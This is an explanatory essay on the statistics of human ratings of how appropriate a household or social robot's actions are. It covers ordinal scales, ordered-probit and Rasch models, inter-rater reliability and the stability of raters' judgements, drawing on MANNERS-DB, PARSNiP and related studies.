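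The score doesn't include the rater's reason. Two people might both give vacuuming a 2, one because of the noise and the other because a toddler's fingers are near the brushes. A quieter motor would address only the first concern.

A score is also a poor measure of how much harm an action could do. Interrupting a guest's anecdote and carrying boiling soup over a baby could both get a 1, the lowest score. A robot with only these scores would have no basis for preferring the interruption.

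A 5 can mean that an action is required or merely that it is welcome. Picking up a dropped inhaler for someone struggling to breathe would get a 5, and bringing a coaster might too, even though leaving the inhaler on the floor would be awful and nobody would mind a missing coaster. Raters can express this difference if they also rate failing to do the action. In the dictator game, "give $0" is one of the rated actions, and Krupka and Weber found that 82% of raters called it very inappropriate.

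A rating of one action doesn't show whether that action is better than doing nothing. Suppose a robot carrying drinks scores a 3 at two parties. At one, the guests are thirsty, and standing idle would score a 2. At the other, the guests are listening to a speech, and standing idle would score a 5. The robot has reason to carry drinks at the first party but to wait at the second, even though carrying drinks scores a 3 at both.

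A team can easily recover some of this information by asking raters to score the omission, pick a reason from a list, and say how bad the worst likely result would be. Each added question makes the task longer, however, so a team with a fixed budget would get fewer scenes rated.

### The person in the robot's path

Raters of living-room pictures judge what happens to somebody else. In *PARSNiP* (Zhou, Vroon and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, 30 people each met a real robot eight times on a 1.2-metre-wide path marked with tape on the floor. An operator steered the robot, a wheeled Husky about 90 centimetres long, by hand. It blocked the path, squeezed people to one side, swerved towards them, stopped close by or suddenly accelerated. In one of the eight encounters it stood still.

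Afterwards the participants watched the recordings of themselves in two-second clips and rated the robot's behaviour in each from −3 (completely inappropriate) to 3 (completely appropriate). They also rated their emotions and how much attention they had paid. For any clip they rated below 3, they picked reasons from a list, such as a sharp turn or the robot being "too close" or "too noisy".

Cutting the encounters into clips shows how quickly appropriateness can change. A robot that is no trouble at seven metres may be in the way a few seconds later. A still picture with one score per action can't record that change.

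Zhou and colleagues then trained models to infer the ratings from the movements of the person and the robot. Accuracy was 63% with movement alone, 68% when the models also used estimates of emotion and attention computed from the movements, and 79% when they used participants' own reports of their emotions and attention. A robot in a corridor doesn't have those reports, so 68% is the more realistic figure. Still, the result suggests that models trained on such ratings, unlike those trained on picture datasets, could let a robot detect that someone is uncomfortable and back off, even if it had predicted a good score.

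People gave these ratings after all eight encounters, while watching themselves on video, so the ratings aren't quite live reactions either. But they do come from people who had been in the robot's way. Most were under 35 and Dutch, and few had any experience with robots. Measuring how far observers misjudge such encounters would require showing the same clips to strangers and comparing the scores.

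An earlier experiment gives some reason to expect that people rate a robot differently in person than in pictures. In *Detecting Perceived Appropriateness of a Robot's Social Positioning Behavior from Non-Verbal Cues*, by Vroon, Englebienne and Evers, a robot repeatedly approached 30 people to deliver a spoken message, while the researchers varied its distance and the background noise. Neither distance nor noise, separately or together, affected how people rated the robot's behaviour, and differences between people mattered more. In contrast, distance clearly affected the scores for the living-room pictures used by Tjomsland and colleagues. The two results may not conflict, because 30 people are too few to rule out a modest effect and delivering a message is less intrusive than mopping. But a robot that had learned the right distance from pictures could still be wrong about the particular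 person it was approaching.

### Whether human manners apply to robots

Much of the available data concerns people's manners towards each other. In the American survey, for example, raters judged human behaviours in places people use. Applying those ratings to a robot assumes that people expect the same behaviour from robots as from humans.

Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021), in *Making Appearances*, tested this by having either a person or a robot come too close to participants. Participants were more lenient towards the robot, showing fewer signs of feeling crowded, such as stepping back, leaning away or avoiding eye contact. The evidence is somewhat shaky because an earlier analysis of the same experiment led the researchers to a different conclusion, which they now call premature.

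Joosse and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants walked up to a robot and 40% of them stopped less than 45 centimetres away, inside Hall's intimate zone. This makes the high scores for close-range conversation in the living-room pictures a little less strange, although choosing to walk up to a robot is different from having one roll up to you.

People who are lenient about how close a robot stands may not be lenient about its other behavior. A guest might let a robot stand closer than they would let a stranger, but object far more strongly to the robot picking up the baby than to a stranger doing so. Some features of robots, such as motor noise, also have no human equivalent, so a survey of human manners would not cover them. In their second experiment, Joosse and colleagues varied a robot's height, speed and noise as it approached, and found that noise could improve people's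 impression of the approach by signalling what the robot was about to do.

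## What the numbers 1 to 5 mean

The points on a 1-to-5 scale are ordered, but the distances between them are unknown. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) notes that researchers could relabel the points of such an ordinal scale 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information. Averaging the scores nevertheless assumes that these distances are equal.

Uneven gaps between the grades can change which action has the higher average. Suppose three raters give action A the scores 2, 4 and 4, and action B the scores 3, 3 and 3. A has the higher average, 3.33 to 3. But raters may see a large difference between a 2 (rude) and a 3 (acceptable), and hardly any between the grades above that. If the five points stand for 0, 1, 4, 4.5 and 5, then A's scores are worth 1, 4.5 and 4.5, and B's are worth 4 each. The same ratings now give B the higher average, 4 to 3.33.

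Less unusual numbers would also put B ahead. Action A has one rating of 2 and two ratings of 4 where B has 3s, so B scores higher whenever the step from 2 to 3 is more than twice as large as the step from 3 to 4.

For some pairs of actions, the spacing between scale points can't change which one has the higher average. If A had scored 3, 4 and 4, no set of rising numbers could put B ahead. The general condition is stochastic dominance. One action dominates another if, at every point on the scale, its share of ratings at or below that point is no larger than the other's. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking for dominance before comparing averages. In its invented example, 100 Marines and 100 college students report on a five-point scale how often they feel sad. The students have the higher mean, 3.62 against 2.75, but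 30% of the Marines and only 20% of the students answer "always". Neither group dominates, so calling the students sadder leaves out an important difference at the top of the scale.

The invented living-room example from the start also fails this check. Serving drinks scored 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1, while starting a conversation scored 3 from everyone. Serving drinks has the higher mean, 3.2 to 3.0, but that lead depends on how far apart the points on the scale are assumed to be.

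### A hidden judgement behind each score

The ordered-probit model does not assume equal steps. It supposes that each rater has a hidden judgement of how appropriate an action is, which can be any number on a continuous line. The judgements about one action follow a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ. Four thresholds, τ_1 to τ_4, cut the line into five pieces, and a rater whose judgement lies between τ_3 and τ_4 gives a 4. The probability of score k is

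P(y = k) = Φ((τ_k − μ)/σ) − Φ((τ_{k−1} − μ)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The outermost thresholds, τ_0 and τ_5, are minus and plus infinity.

Syiem and Velloso explain how the thresholds follow from the share of ratings at each number. If 10% of ratings are 1s, the first threshold is at −1.28, because 10% of a standard normal distribution lies below that point. If another 15% are 2s, the second is at −0.67, the point with 25% below it. In practice, software estimates the thresholds together with the effects on the hidden scale. Researchers usually assume that all the actions share the same thresholds, but the gaps between thresholds can differ.

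The model shows a problem with averages even when the gaps are equal. The table below uses thresholds of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 and four invented actions.

| Action | Hidden mean μ | Spread σ | Share of 5s | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 84% | 4.84 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 60% | 4.23 |
| E | 5.5 | 2 | 69% | 4.44 |
| F | 7 | 2 | 89% | 4.84 |

C and D have the same hidden mean, but D's mean rating is about 0.6 lower because its judgements are more spread out. A wider spread produces more very high and very low judgements. The very high ones still become 5s, because the scale stops there, while the low ones become 3s, 2s and 1s. When the hidden mean is in the middle of the scale, the high and low judgements balance out, and when it is near the bottom, a wider spread raises the mean rating.

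Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, showed that this produces three kinds of error. An analyst who compares mean ratings will find a difference between C and D although their hidden means are equal (a false alarm), find no difference between C and F although their hidden means differ (a miss), and put C ahead of E although E has the higher hidden mean (an inversion). Averaging several ordinal questions did not fix the problem, and they found no sure way to detect it by treating the scores as numbers. They also surveyed every article in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", the usual name for such scales, and found that all those that analysed ordinal data treated the steps as equal.

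The inversion is less of a problem for averages than it sounds. At each point from 1 to 4, E has a larger share of its ratings at or below that point than C does, so C has the higher average however the five points are spaced. E's higher hidden mean comes from assuming that the unobserved judgements behind its 5s extend far above the top threshold, as a normal curve would. A robot choosing between the two should probably pick C, which hardly anyone scores below 4.

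Something similar came up in the discussion of *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018), a blog post in which Kruschke compared the star ratings of two films. One film had the higher average, but an ordered-probit model ranked the other higher. One reader preferred the film that the model ranked lower. Kruschke replied that there were many reasons not to judge a film by its hidden mean alone, and that film ratings are hard to interpret anyway because reviewers select themselves. The reader then pointed out that the lower-ranked film had, in effect, 4s in place of some of the other's 1s.

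The five probabilities are probably the useful part of the model for a robot, because they show how many people are likely to object, which neither μ nor the mean rating shows.

### How uneven the steps are in practice

People who defend averaging can accept all of this and reply that real raters space the points fairly evenly. The best evidence for this is in Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, revised June 2026), a paper on economists' use of life-satisfaction scales. It responds to earlier work by Bond and Lang, who showed that some respacing of the scale can reverse virtually any finding based on it.

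Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. The participants then used sliders, which started at random positions, to place the points of the scale along a line and show how far apart they had taken the points to be. The researchers measured unevenness as the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the largest possible standard deviation. A value of 0 means that all the gaps are equal, and 1 means that a single gap takes up the whole scale.

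The average was 0.17 in the preferred analysis, which kept only people who passed the attention and comprehension checks. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few people scored above 0.5. Other methods mostly gave averages between 0.12 and 0.17. In one, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units.

The same formula gives the spacing 0, 1, 4, 4.5 and 5 an unevenness of 0.48, so hardly anyone in the experiment used the scale that unevenly. But an unevenness of only 0.13, which is quite ordinary, could erase action A's lead of a third of a point over action B. The two tie when the points are at about 1, 2.05, 3.32, 3.95 and 5.

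Published findings were more robust. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Changing the spacing between scale points could reverse the sign of about 60% of the estimates, but only about 25% if the spacing stayed within the range their experiments made plausible. Plausible spacings could reverse almost none of the main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level. The relative sizes of effects were much more sensitive to spacing. For example, the amount of income that would make up for losing a job changed substantially.

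Average ratings are usually reliable for deciding which of two things scores higher when the difference is clear and precisely estimated. They are less reliable for judging the size of that difference, such as the claim that moving the robot back a metre does twice as much good as turning the music down.

Averages also work better when few ratings are at the ends of the scale. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) collected 1-to-7 ratings of video captions and reports low skew and little crowding at either end, which it gives as a reason to expect similar results from linear and ordinal models. Appropriateness ratings can be much more skewed, as they were for keeping all the money in the dictator game.

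The life-satisfaction results are limited evidence about appropriateness ratings, for two reasons. People may be more likely to think in equal steps when a scale has eleven numbered points than when it has five points with labels such as "very inappropriate". Also, the economists' estimates often come from thousands of people, while a robot may have to compare two actions in one room using three or fifteen ratings of each.

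Researchers have argued for nearly a century about whether to treat ratings like these as an interval scale, with equal steps between the numbers. According to Syiem and Velloso, most researchers agree that nobody should do this with answers to a single question, but they still disagree about totals over several related questions. An appropriateness rating is an answer to a single question. Yet when Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers from a leading 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, they found that 319 of the 527 statistical tests they classified assumed equal steps. Of these, 154 were "non-parametric" tests, which researchers often choose because they think such tests avoid the assumption. Syiem and Velloso recommend ordinal models, which modern software has made easy to fit.

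But switching models doesn't remove every assumption. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that Bond and Lang's objection applies to ordered-probit models in much the same way. Stretching the hidden line unevenly means the distribution on it is no longer normal, and it may change the ranking of the hidden means.

### Whether one person's 4 is another's 4

So far we have assumed that raters use the scale in the same way. Suppose that Ana scores vacuuming 1 and serving drinks 5, while Ben and Cleo both score vacuuming 4 and serving drinks 3. Serving drinks has the higher average, 3.67 to 3. But if Ben and Cleo avoid strong scores, and their 4 and 3 are equivalent to Ana's 5 and 1, vacuuming has the higher average, 3.67 to 2.33. If they are almost indifferent between the two, the original averages are fairer. Ben and Cleo would give the same scores in either case, so we can't tell from the scores which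 averages to use.

*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) analyses this problem for ratings of computer-written text. It treats a score as an estimate of utility, the benefit a person gets from an outcome. Adding a constant to all of someone's utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change that person's preferences. But it can change the average across people, because someone who spreads their scores widely has more influence on it.

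Giving all raters the same 1-to-5 scale isn't enough to make their scores comparable. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky build on a 2003 proof by Boutilier that it is sufficient for raters to agree on which outcomes are best and worst and to assign those outcomes the same two values. The ends of the scale then mean the same thing to everyone, and the scores in between can be compared.

Researchers can try to meet this condition with anchoring examples, which show raters what deserves the lowest score and what deserves the highest. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think this could work for translation, where a correct and an incorrect version can serve as references, but not for stories, which can be excellent in too many different ways. Rating a robot's behavior in a living room is more like rating stories, because one guest's ideal robot may bring drinks all evening while another guest would prefer it put away.

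Anchors also don't guarantee that raters will agree. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed scores that 15 trained raters had given to summaries of news articles. The guidelines described several points of each 7-point scale, such as "impossible to understand" for a 1 on coherence. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.31 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect, partly because so many scores were 7s. Anchors can also replace the raters' norms with the researchers' own, as SocNav1's guidelines partly did.

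Averages can misrepresent even a single rater who spaces the points evenly, because the rater has to round. Suppose someone's unrounded judgements run from 0 to 5 and they round up to a whole number. They rate two actions in each of two rooms. They judge action X to be exactly 3 in both rooms, so it scores 3 and 3. They judge action Y to be 2.1 in one room and 3.1 in the other, so it scores 3 and 4. Y has the higher average score, 3.5 against 3, although its unrounded judgements average only 2.6 against 3 for X.

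Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the general rule. If r is the amount that rounding adds, averaged over the outcomes, the ratings reverse the true preference for X over Y whenever

(true mean of X) − (true mean of Y) < r_Y − r_X.

In the example, 0.4 is less than 0.9 − 0. Rounding adds at most one point, so this can only happen when the true means are less than a point apart. Gaps this small are common among the better candidate actions, the ones a robot has to choose between.

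A continuous scale, such as a slider from 0 to 100, removes most of the rounding. People can still space their judgements unevenly, and one person can still use only the range from 0 to 10 while another uses 90 to 100. The gain may also be small. When Kaiser and Lepinteur collected both whole-number and continuous answers about life satisfaction, the two gave almost identical results.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested the ratings with stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, a 2020 language model. They expected readers to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to those of the smallest model, and to see no difference between human stories and those of the largest. Ninety crowd workers read stories for five prompts and rated them on a 5-point scale. The workers also estimated the percentage chance that one writer was better than another, a method the researchers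 call system-level probabilistic assessment.

The percentage estimates recovered all five expected preferences, while the ratings recovered two. The ratings put the four models in the expected order of size, but only the gap between the two smallest models was statistically significant. The largest model also scored significantly higher than the human writers. The five expectations came from earlier research, so the test can't prove that the ratings were wrong about the human stories. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that the sample was large enough, but they calculated this from the differences they had observed, so it adds little to the significance tests.

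The percentages compare two options, so they don't show whether people want either one. A 90% chance that people prefer drinks to vacuuming also doesn't mean that they prefer drinks strongly.

### Correcting for raters' habits

Raters in different countries can have different response styles, or habits in using a scale. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) measured two such habits by having each participant give 36 ratings from 1 to 5. Japanese participants averaged 2.70 and gave a 1 or a 5 in 26% of their ratings. Argentine and Italian participants averaged just under 2 and gave a 1 or a 5 in 48%. The Japanese ratings were higher for both positive and negative descriptions, which suggests that the difference reflects how participants used the scale more than how much they liked the music.

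These habits can also distort tests of a model. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares language models' answers with Europeans' survey answers, includes a simulated model that always chooses the exact midpoint. Its answers reflect no opinions, but they are closer to those of groups who avoid the ends of the scale than to those of other groups. Similarly, a robot's model that predicted a 3 for everything would seem best at predicting the ratings of cautious raters.

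The simplest correction is a rater offset. Researchers subtract each person's average from their scores, or have a model learn the adjustment, as StARS does. This works for someone who scores everything half a point too high, provided they have scored enough scenes and the scenes were typical. If one person's scores for vacuuming have a standard deviation of 1.2 across scenes, their average over 21 scenes still has a standard error of about 0.26 points.

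An offset doesn't correct for a rater who uses only 2, 3 and 4. Dividing by the rater's standard deviation, which gives a z-score, spreads those scores out. But it doesn't even out unequal steps between points on the scale, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out, and it treats a rater who is truly indifferent like one who is reluctant to give extreme scores.

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989 and examiners use to allow for strict and lenient markers, combines an adjustment for raters with unequal steps. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, set out its terms for ratings of hate speech. Applied to appropriateness, the model is

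log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k,

where P_k is the probability of score k and θ is how appropriate the action is in that scene. The difficulty δ allows for several questions about the same action, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for moving from score k−1 to score k.

Suppose there is one question with δ = 0, θ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5 between 3 and 4. For a rater of average severity (α = 0), the log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 0.5, so about 62% of this rater's 3s and 4s will be 4s. For a severe rater with α = 1, only 38% will be. When the model is used to estimate appropriateness from the scores, a 4 from the severe rater is therefore stronger evidence that the action is appropriate than a 4 from the average rater.

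The correction can change the results. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a version that also gives each rater personal thresholds, which can detect raters who stay in the middle of the scale. By raw averages, a model called T5 ranked first among the AI systems, and the best system trained on human feedback came third. After correction, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries, partly because severe raters had scored one of the two. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept. They fitted the model separately to each system's summaries because a joint version did not work, so the new ranking compares scores from separately estimated scales and may not be reliable.

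The Rasch model also needs overlap between raters. If one group scores only crowded rooms and another only quiet ones, nobody can tell whether lower scores come from severe raters or unwelcome actions. Each scene should have several raters, and those raters should also score other scenes with different co-raters.

The model can also show when five points are too many. The thresholds should rise from one score to the next, and if they are out of order, some score in between is never the most likely answer. In the hate-speech data that Sachdeva and Boudol used, the original researchers had reduced a question about genocide from five answers to two for this reason. When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate the comments, the thresholds for three of the ten questions were in no consistent order. The language models still agreed well with each other on one of these questions, about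 violence, so high agreement doesn't show that raters can tell a 2 from a 3.

Collecting more scores from the same raters does not remove their bias. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) argues that when language models judge other models, more data narrows the margin of error but leaves the estimate biased. Even with all the study's data, the rankings corrected for bias and the uncorrected rankings ordered roughly one pair of models in ten differently.

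The standard Rasch model assumes that a rater's severity is the same for every subject and doesn't depend on the order of the ratings. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) relaxes both assumptions. Either could easily be false when people rate robots. Someone may be strict about mopping and relaxed about drinks, or may become harsher after twenty pictures of crowded rooms. More flexible models can allow for this, but they have more parameters, and three ratings per scene may not be enough to estimate them.

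Severity is also hard to interpret when the ratings express approval. An examiner who marks every essay down is probably a strict marker. A rater who gives low scores to everything a robot does may also be strict, or may not want a robot in the living room, and the Rasch model would give both kinds of rater the same α and correct for it. To tell them apart, researchers could ask raters to score a few of the same actions when a human helper does them. A rater who scores the human just as low probably has a strict style, while one who objects only to the robot has an opinion about robots that shouldn't be corrected away.

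## How much raters disagree and what the disagreement means

Even when two people use the scale in the same way, one may give a picture a 2 and the other a 5. Researchers usually measure this disagreement with an intraclass correlation. They often publish two versions, one for a single rater's score and one for the average of a panel. The figure for the average is nearly always higher, and readers can easily mistake it for a measure of how much people agree.

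### One rater and the average of many

The calculation starts from a simple model, which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation*. For one action, the score that rater j gives in scene i is

x_ij = μ + b_i + e_ij.

Here μ is the action's mean over all scenes, b_i is how much better or worse the action fits scene i, and e_ij is everything else, including the rater's taste, mood and mistakes. If b has variance σ_b² and e has variance σ_e², the reliability of a single rating is

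r = ICC(1,1) = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_e²).

Averaging over k independent raters divides σ_e² by k. Putting that into the fraction gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

ICC(1,k) = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

Tjomsland and colleagues calculated both figures for all 16 actions in MANNERS-DB, and the table shows six of those actions. The last column gives the formula's estimate of how many raters an average would need to reach 0.8, a value many researchers regard as good.

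| Action | ICC(1,1) | ICC(1,k) | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mopping (circle) | 0.339 | 0.860 | 8 |
| Vacuuming (circle) | 0.317 | 0.848 | 9 |
| Carrying big objects (circle) | 0.256 | 0.805 | 12 |
| Starting a conversation (arrow) | 0.111 | 0.600 | 32 |
| Carrying drinks (circle) | 0.048 | 0.378 | 79 |
| Carrying cold food (circle) | 0.043 | 0.355 | 89 |

Tjomsland and colleagues give k as 15, but their published pairs all imply about 12 raters. With 15 raters, the formula turns 0.317 into 0.874 and 0.043 into 0.403. The dataset does have nearly 15 raters per scene, so perhaps the calculation needed the same number in every scene and some scenes had only 12. The error is small and makes the averages look slightly less reliable than they are.

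An ICC(1,k) of 0.848 means that if a second panel of the same size rated the same scenes, its averages for vacuuming would correlate with the first panel's at about 0.85. Individual raters may still disagree widely. Suppose scores for vacuuming in any one scene have a standard deviation of 1.2, as in the earlier examples. An ICC(1,1) of 0.317 then implies that the scenes' true means have a standard deviation of 0.82. Two people scoring the same scene would typically differ by 1.7 points, only about a third of a point less than the 2.05 points for two people scoring different scenes.

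With enough raters, almost any average becomes reliable. A single rater with a reliability of 0.05 is close to useless, but the average of 100 such raters has a reliability of 0.84. *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance* reports a reliability of 0.168 for a single rater on the trait "control" and 0.752 for the average, which fits a panel of 15. Yet the scores of one pair of raters had a correlation of −0.659, so the dogs that one of them rated highly tended to get low scores from the other.

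The standard error of a mean rating has the same limitation. In the earlier example, it falls from 0.69 with 3 raters to 0.31 with 15, but the standard deviation of the scores stays at about 1.2 however many people answer.

### Low figures without much disagreement

Tjomsland and colleagues suggest that the ICCs for carrying food, drinks and small objects are low because these actions are less intrusive and harder to judge. But an ICC can also be low because people agree that an action is equally suitable in every scene. If 14 of 15 raters gave carrying cold food a 4 in every scene and one gave it a 5, they would agree almost perfectly, but the ICC would be zero or slightly negative because the scenes' means wouldn't differ.

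Estimated reliability tends to be lower when the rated items are similar, an effect statisticians call range restriction. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) demonstrates it with reviews of grant proposals. When the analysis includes only proposals of similar quality, the estimated reliability often drops to zero, even if the same reviewers are reliable enough across all proposals. In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior*, nine experts rated 60 answers from three sources. The ICC for a single expert was 0.93 over all the answers but lower within each source, where the answers were more alike.

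The difference between vacuuming and cold food could therefore come entirely from variation between scenes. If raters disagreed equally about both actions, with a standard deviation of 1.2 within a scene, the scenes' true means would only need a standard deviation of 0.82 for vacuuming and 0.25 for cold food to produce the published figures. Variation between scenes probably explains at least part of the difference, since the scores for serving food and drinks depended much less on where the robot was and which way people faced. The dataset is public, so anyone could check by calculating the standard deviation within each scene.

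A low ICC should also be read cautiously because it compares scores for one action across many scenes, while a robot has to choose between several actions in one scene. The ICC for cold food could be near zero even if everyone preferred it to vacuuming in every scene. Checking whether raters rank the actions in the same order would be more useful. *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* includes a check of this kind. Its three raters agreed only moderately on the scores for chatbots' answers, but for the English answers they all ranked the three chatbots in the same order on empathy, comprehensiveness and personalisation.

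Tjomsland and colleagues also report Cronbach's alpha, which is 0.885 for the circle actions and 0.851 for the arrow actions, and they treat values above 0.70 as good agreement. Alpha measures how closely a set of items are related, as *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* explains. Since there is one alpha for each set of eight actions, the items are presumably the actions. A high alpha then means that answers with a high score for mopping tend to have high scores for vacuuming and the other actions too. If Ana gives all eight actions a 5 and Ben gives all eight a 1, alpha is a perfect 1, even though they disagree as much as the scale allows. If the items were the raters instead, alpha would rise with the number of raters, as ICC(1,k) does, and would again describe the average.

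### Four reasons for different scores

The term e_ij combines several kinds of disagreement that need to be handled differently. A rater may not have looked at the picture. The picture may leave out something that matters, so raters make different assumptions about it. The same rater might give a different score on another day. Or two raters may have looked carefully and imagined the same situation, but wanted different things.

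Researchers can detect careless raters by recording response times, adding questions with an obvious answer and looking for people who give everything the same score. Carelessness is fairly common. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, whose study of moral judgements comes up below, excluded 67 of their 461 participants after the first round for failing an attention check.

Raters' written reasons can show that a scenario is underspecified, as when one rater guessed that the robot was carrying away leftovers. An experiment would be more convincing if half the raters saw the original picture and half saw a version that shows the robot's errand. If the scores are closer together in the second group, part of the disagreement came from the missing information.

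More information won't remove every disagreement. *GRACE* gives the example of a home with small children, where one person wants the robot to carry only light things for safety and another wants it to carry several heavy things at once to finish sooner. These two people could watch the same video and still give different scores.

Researchers can separate lasting differences like this from passing moods only if several people rate the same scenes and each person rates some of them twice. MANNERS-DB has many raters per scene, but its published reliability figures don't separate the two. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how dominant a face looked correlated at 0.62 with their own earlier ratings but only 0.37 with other people's. Roughly 37% of the variation was shared, 25% was stable personal taste, and 38% changed from one round to the next. For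 ratings of gender in unfamiliar faces, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, which leaves little room for personal taste.

Even with repeated ratings, a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings could reflect either personal taste or a response style. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* therefore separates this tendency from the person's reactions to particular voices, and counts only those reactions as personal taste.

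### Asking the same people again

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to rate six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. The scale had seven points, from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". About a week later, the same people rated the same dilemmas with the characters' names changed. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, by nearly two points, and 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other.

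Few of these changes seemed to come from careful reconsideration. People who had already changed their rating of a dilemma were more likely than others to change it in a third round. Those who reported changing their minds after thinking or talking about a dilemma made only about one in six of the changes.

The correlation between the first two rounds was nevertheless 0.66, so about two thirds of the variation between people's ratings of a dilemma was still there a week later. In the robot ratings for vacuuming, 32% of the variation comes from the scenes and 68% from everything else. If two thirds of that 68% also lasted, lasting differences between people would account for about 45% of the variation, more than the scenes do. This is a guess, because ratings of vacuuming may be more or less stable than ratings of killing one person to save five. The lasting differences would also include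 response styles.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, with six pairs of patients repeated throughout. In the larger of two studies, the 52 people analyzed gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. On controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer 12 to 14% of the time. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 18% across both studies, but the detailed results for controversial pairs run from 10 to 14%.

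For one of these pairs, participants' choices were split almost evenly, with 53% for one patient and 47% for the other. Asking each person only once would have left it unclear whether people had firm and opposite views or were choosing more or less at random, so repeating the question was useful. If everyone had been choosing at random, the average person would have given their more common answer about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 86%, so most of the disagreement was between people with fairly settled preferences.

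People look less consistent in another result. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of different people. Part of the inconsistency comes from the method, because each single-session model had at most 60 choices to learn from. Even when the researchers generated the choices from a fixed rule, the models agreed only 89% of the time. The models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, so the 7-point gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with each other.

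Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They changed most when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards, and people who weighed more facts about the patients gave less stable answers than people who relied on one or two.

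Both kidney studies used choices rather than ratings, and a 1-to-5 score can change by a point without changing anyone's decision. But this instability is still a problem for a robot, because people's answers were least stable when two options were nearly equal, which is when a small change in scores can change what the robot does. Slower answers aren't necessarily more reliable either. For one controversial pair, Boerstler and colleagues found that answers matching a person's usual choice took 9.1 seconds on average, while the others took 13.7.

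It isn't clear which changes in people's answers a robot should follow. Some participants in the larger study relied on fewer and fewer facts as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or working out what mattered to them, which would make the later ones better. The choices look the same either way, so researchers would have to ask people why their answers changed.

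The raters in MannersDB+ scored about 21 scenes each. A basic check of whether people rate robot actions consistently would be to show each of the 444 raters two of their scenes again, preferably on another day. This would add about 10% to the cost and give almost 900 repeated annotations, each covering nine actions.

### Differences between groups

Some lasting differences are between demographic groups, and finding them takes many raters per item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. For one part of the dataset, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in each combination of age group and race or ethnicity. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a conversation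 counted as unsafe for any rater who answered "yes" to at least one.

Which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, but white raters were the most likely to pick their group's most popular answer. These measures can differ because reliability measures usually subtract the agreement that people would reach by chance. If a group calls almost every conversation safe, its members will often give the same answer, but a reliability measure will count little of that agreement. Whether one group "agrees more" about what robots should do would also depend on the measure.

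Groups may also differ in their average scores, but this is hard to establish for a single scene. After exclusions, Aroyo and colleagues had between 13 and 25 raters in each racial or ethnic group. With 22 people in each of two groups and a standard deviation of 1.2, the difference between the groups' mean ratings has a standard error of 0.36. A study of that size would often miss a real difference of half a point in one scene. Researchers can pool many scenes to find a general difference, but MannersDB+ has only three raters per scene, too few to show how groups differ in their ratings of a particular living room.

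### Whether to remove raters who disagree

Filtering out careless raters matters most when a robot has to take objections seriously. Suppose that 15% of raters click at random on a 1-to-5 scale. They will give a 1 to about one action in five, even when nobody minds the action, so about 3% of all scores will be accidental 1s. With 15 raters per scene, any given action would receive at least one accidental 1 in about 37% of scenes. A robot that avoided every action with a single 1 would often fail to act because of these accidental scores.

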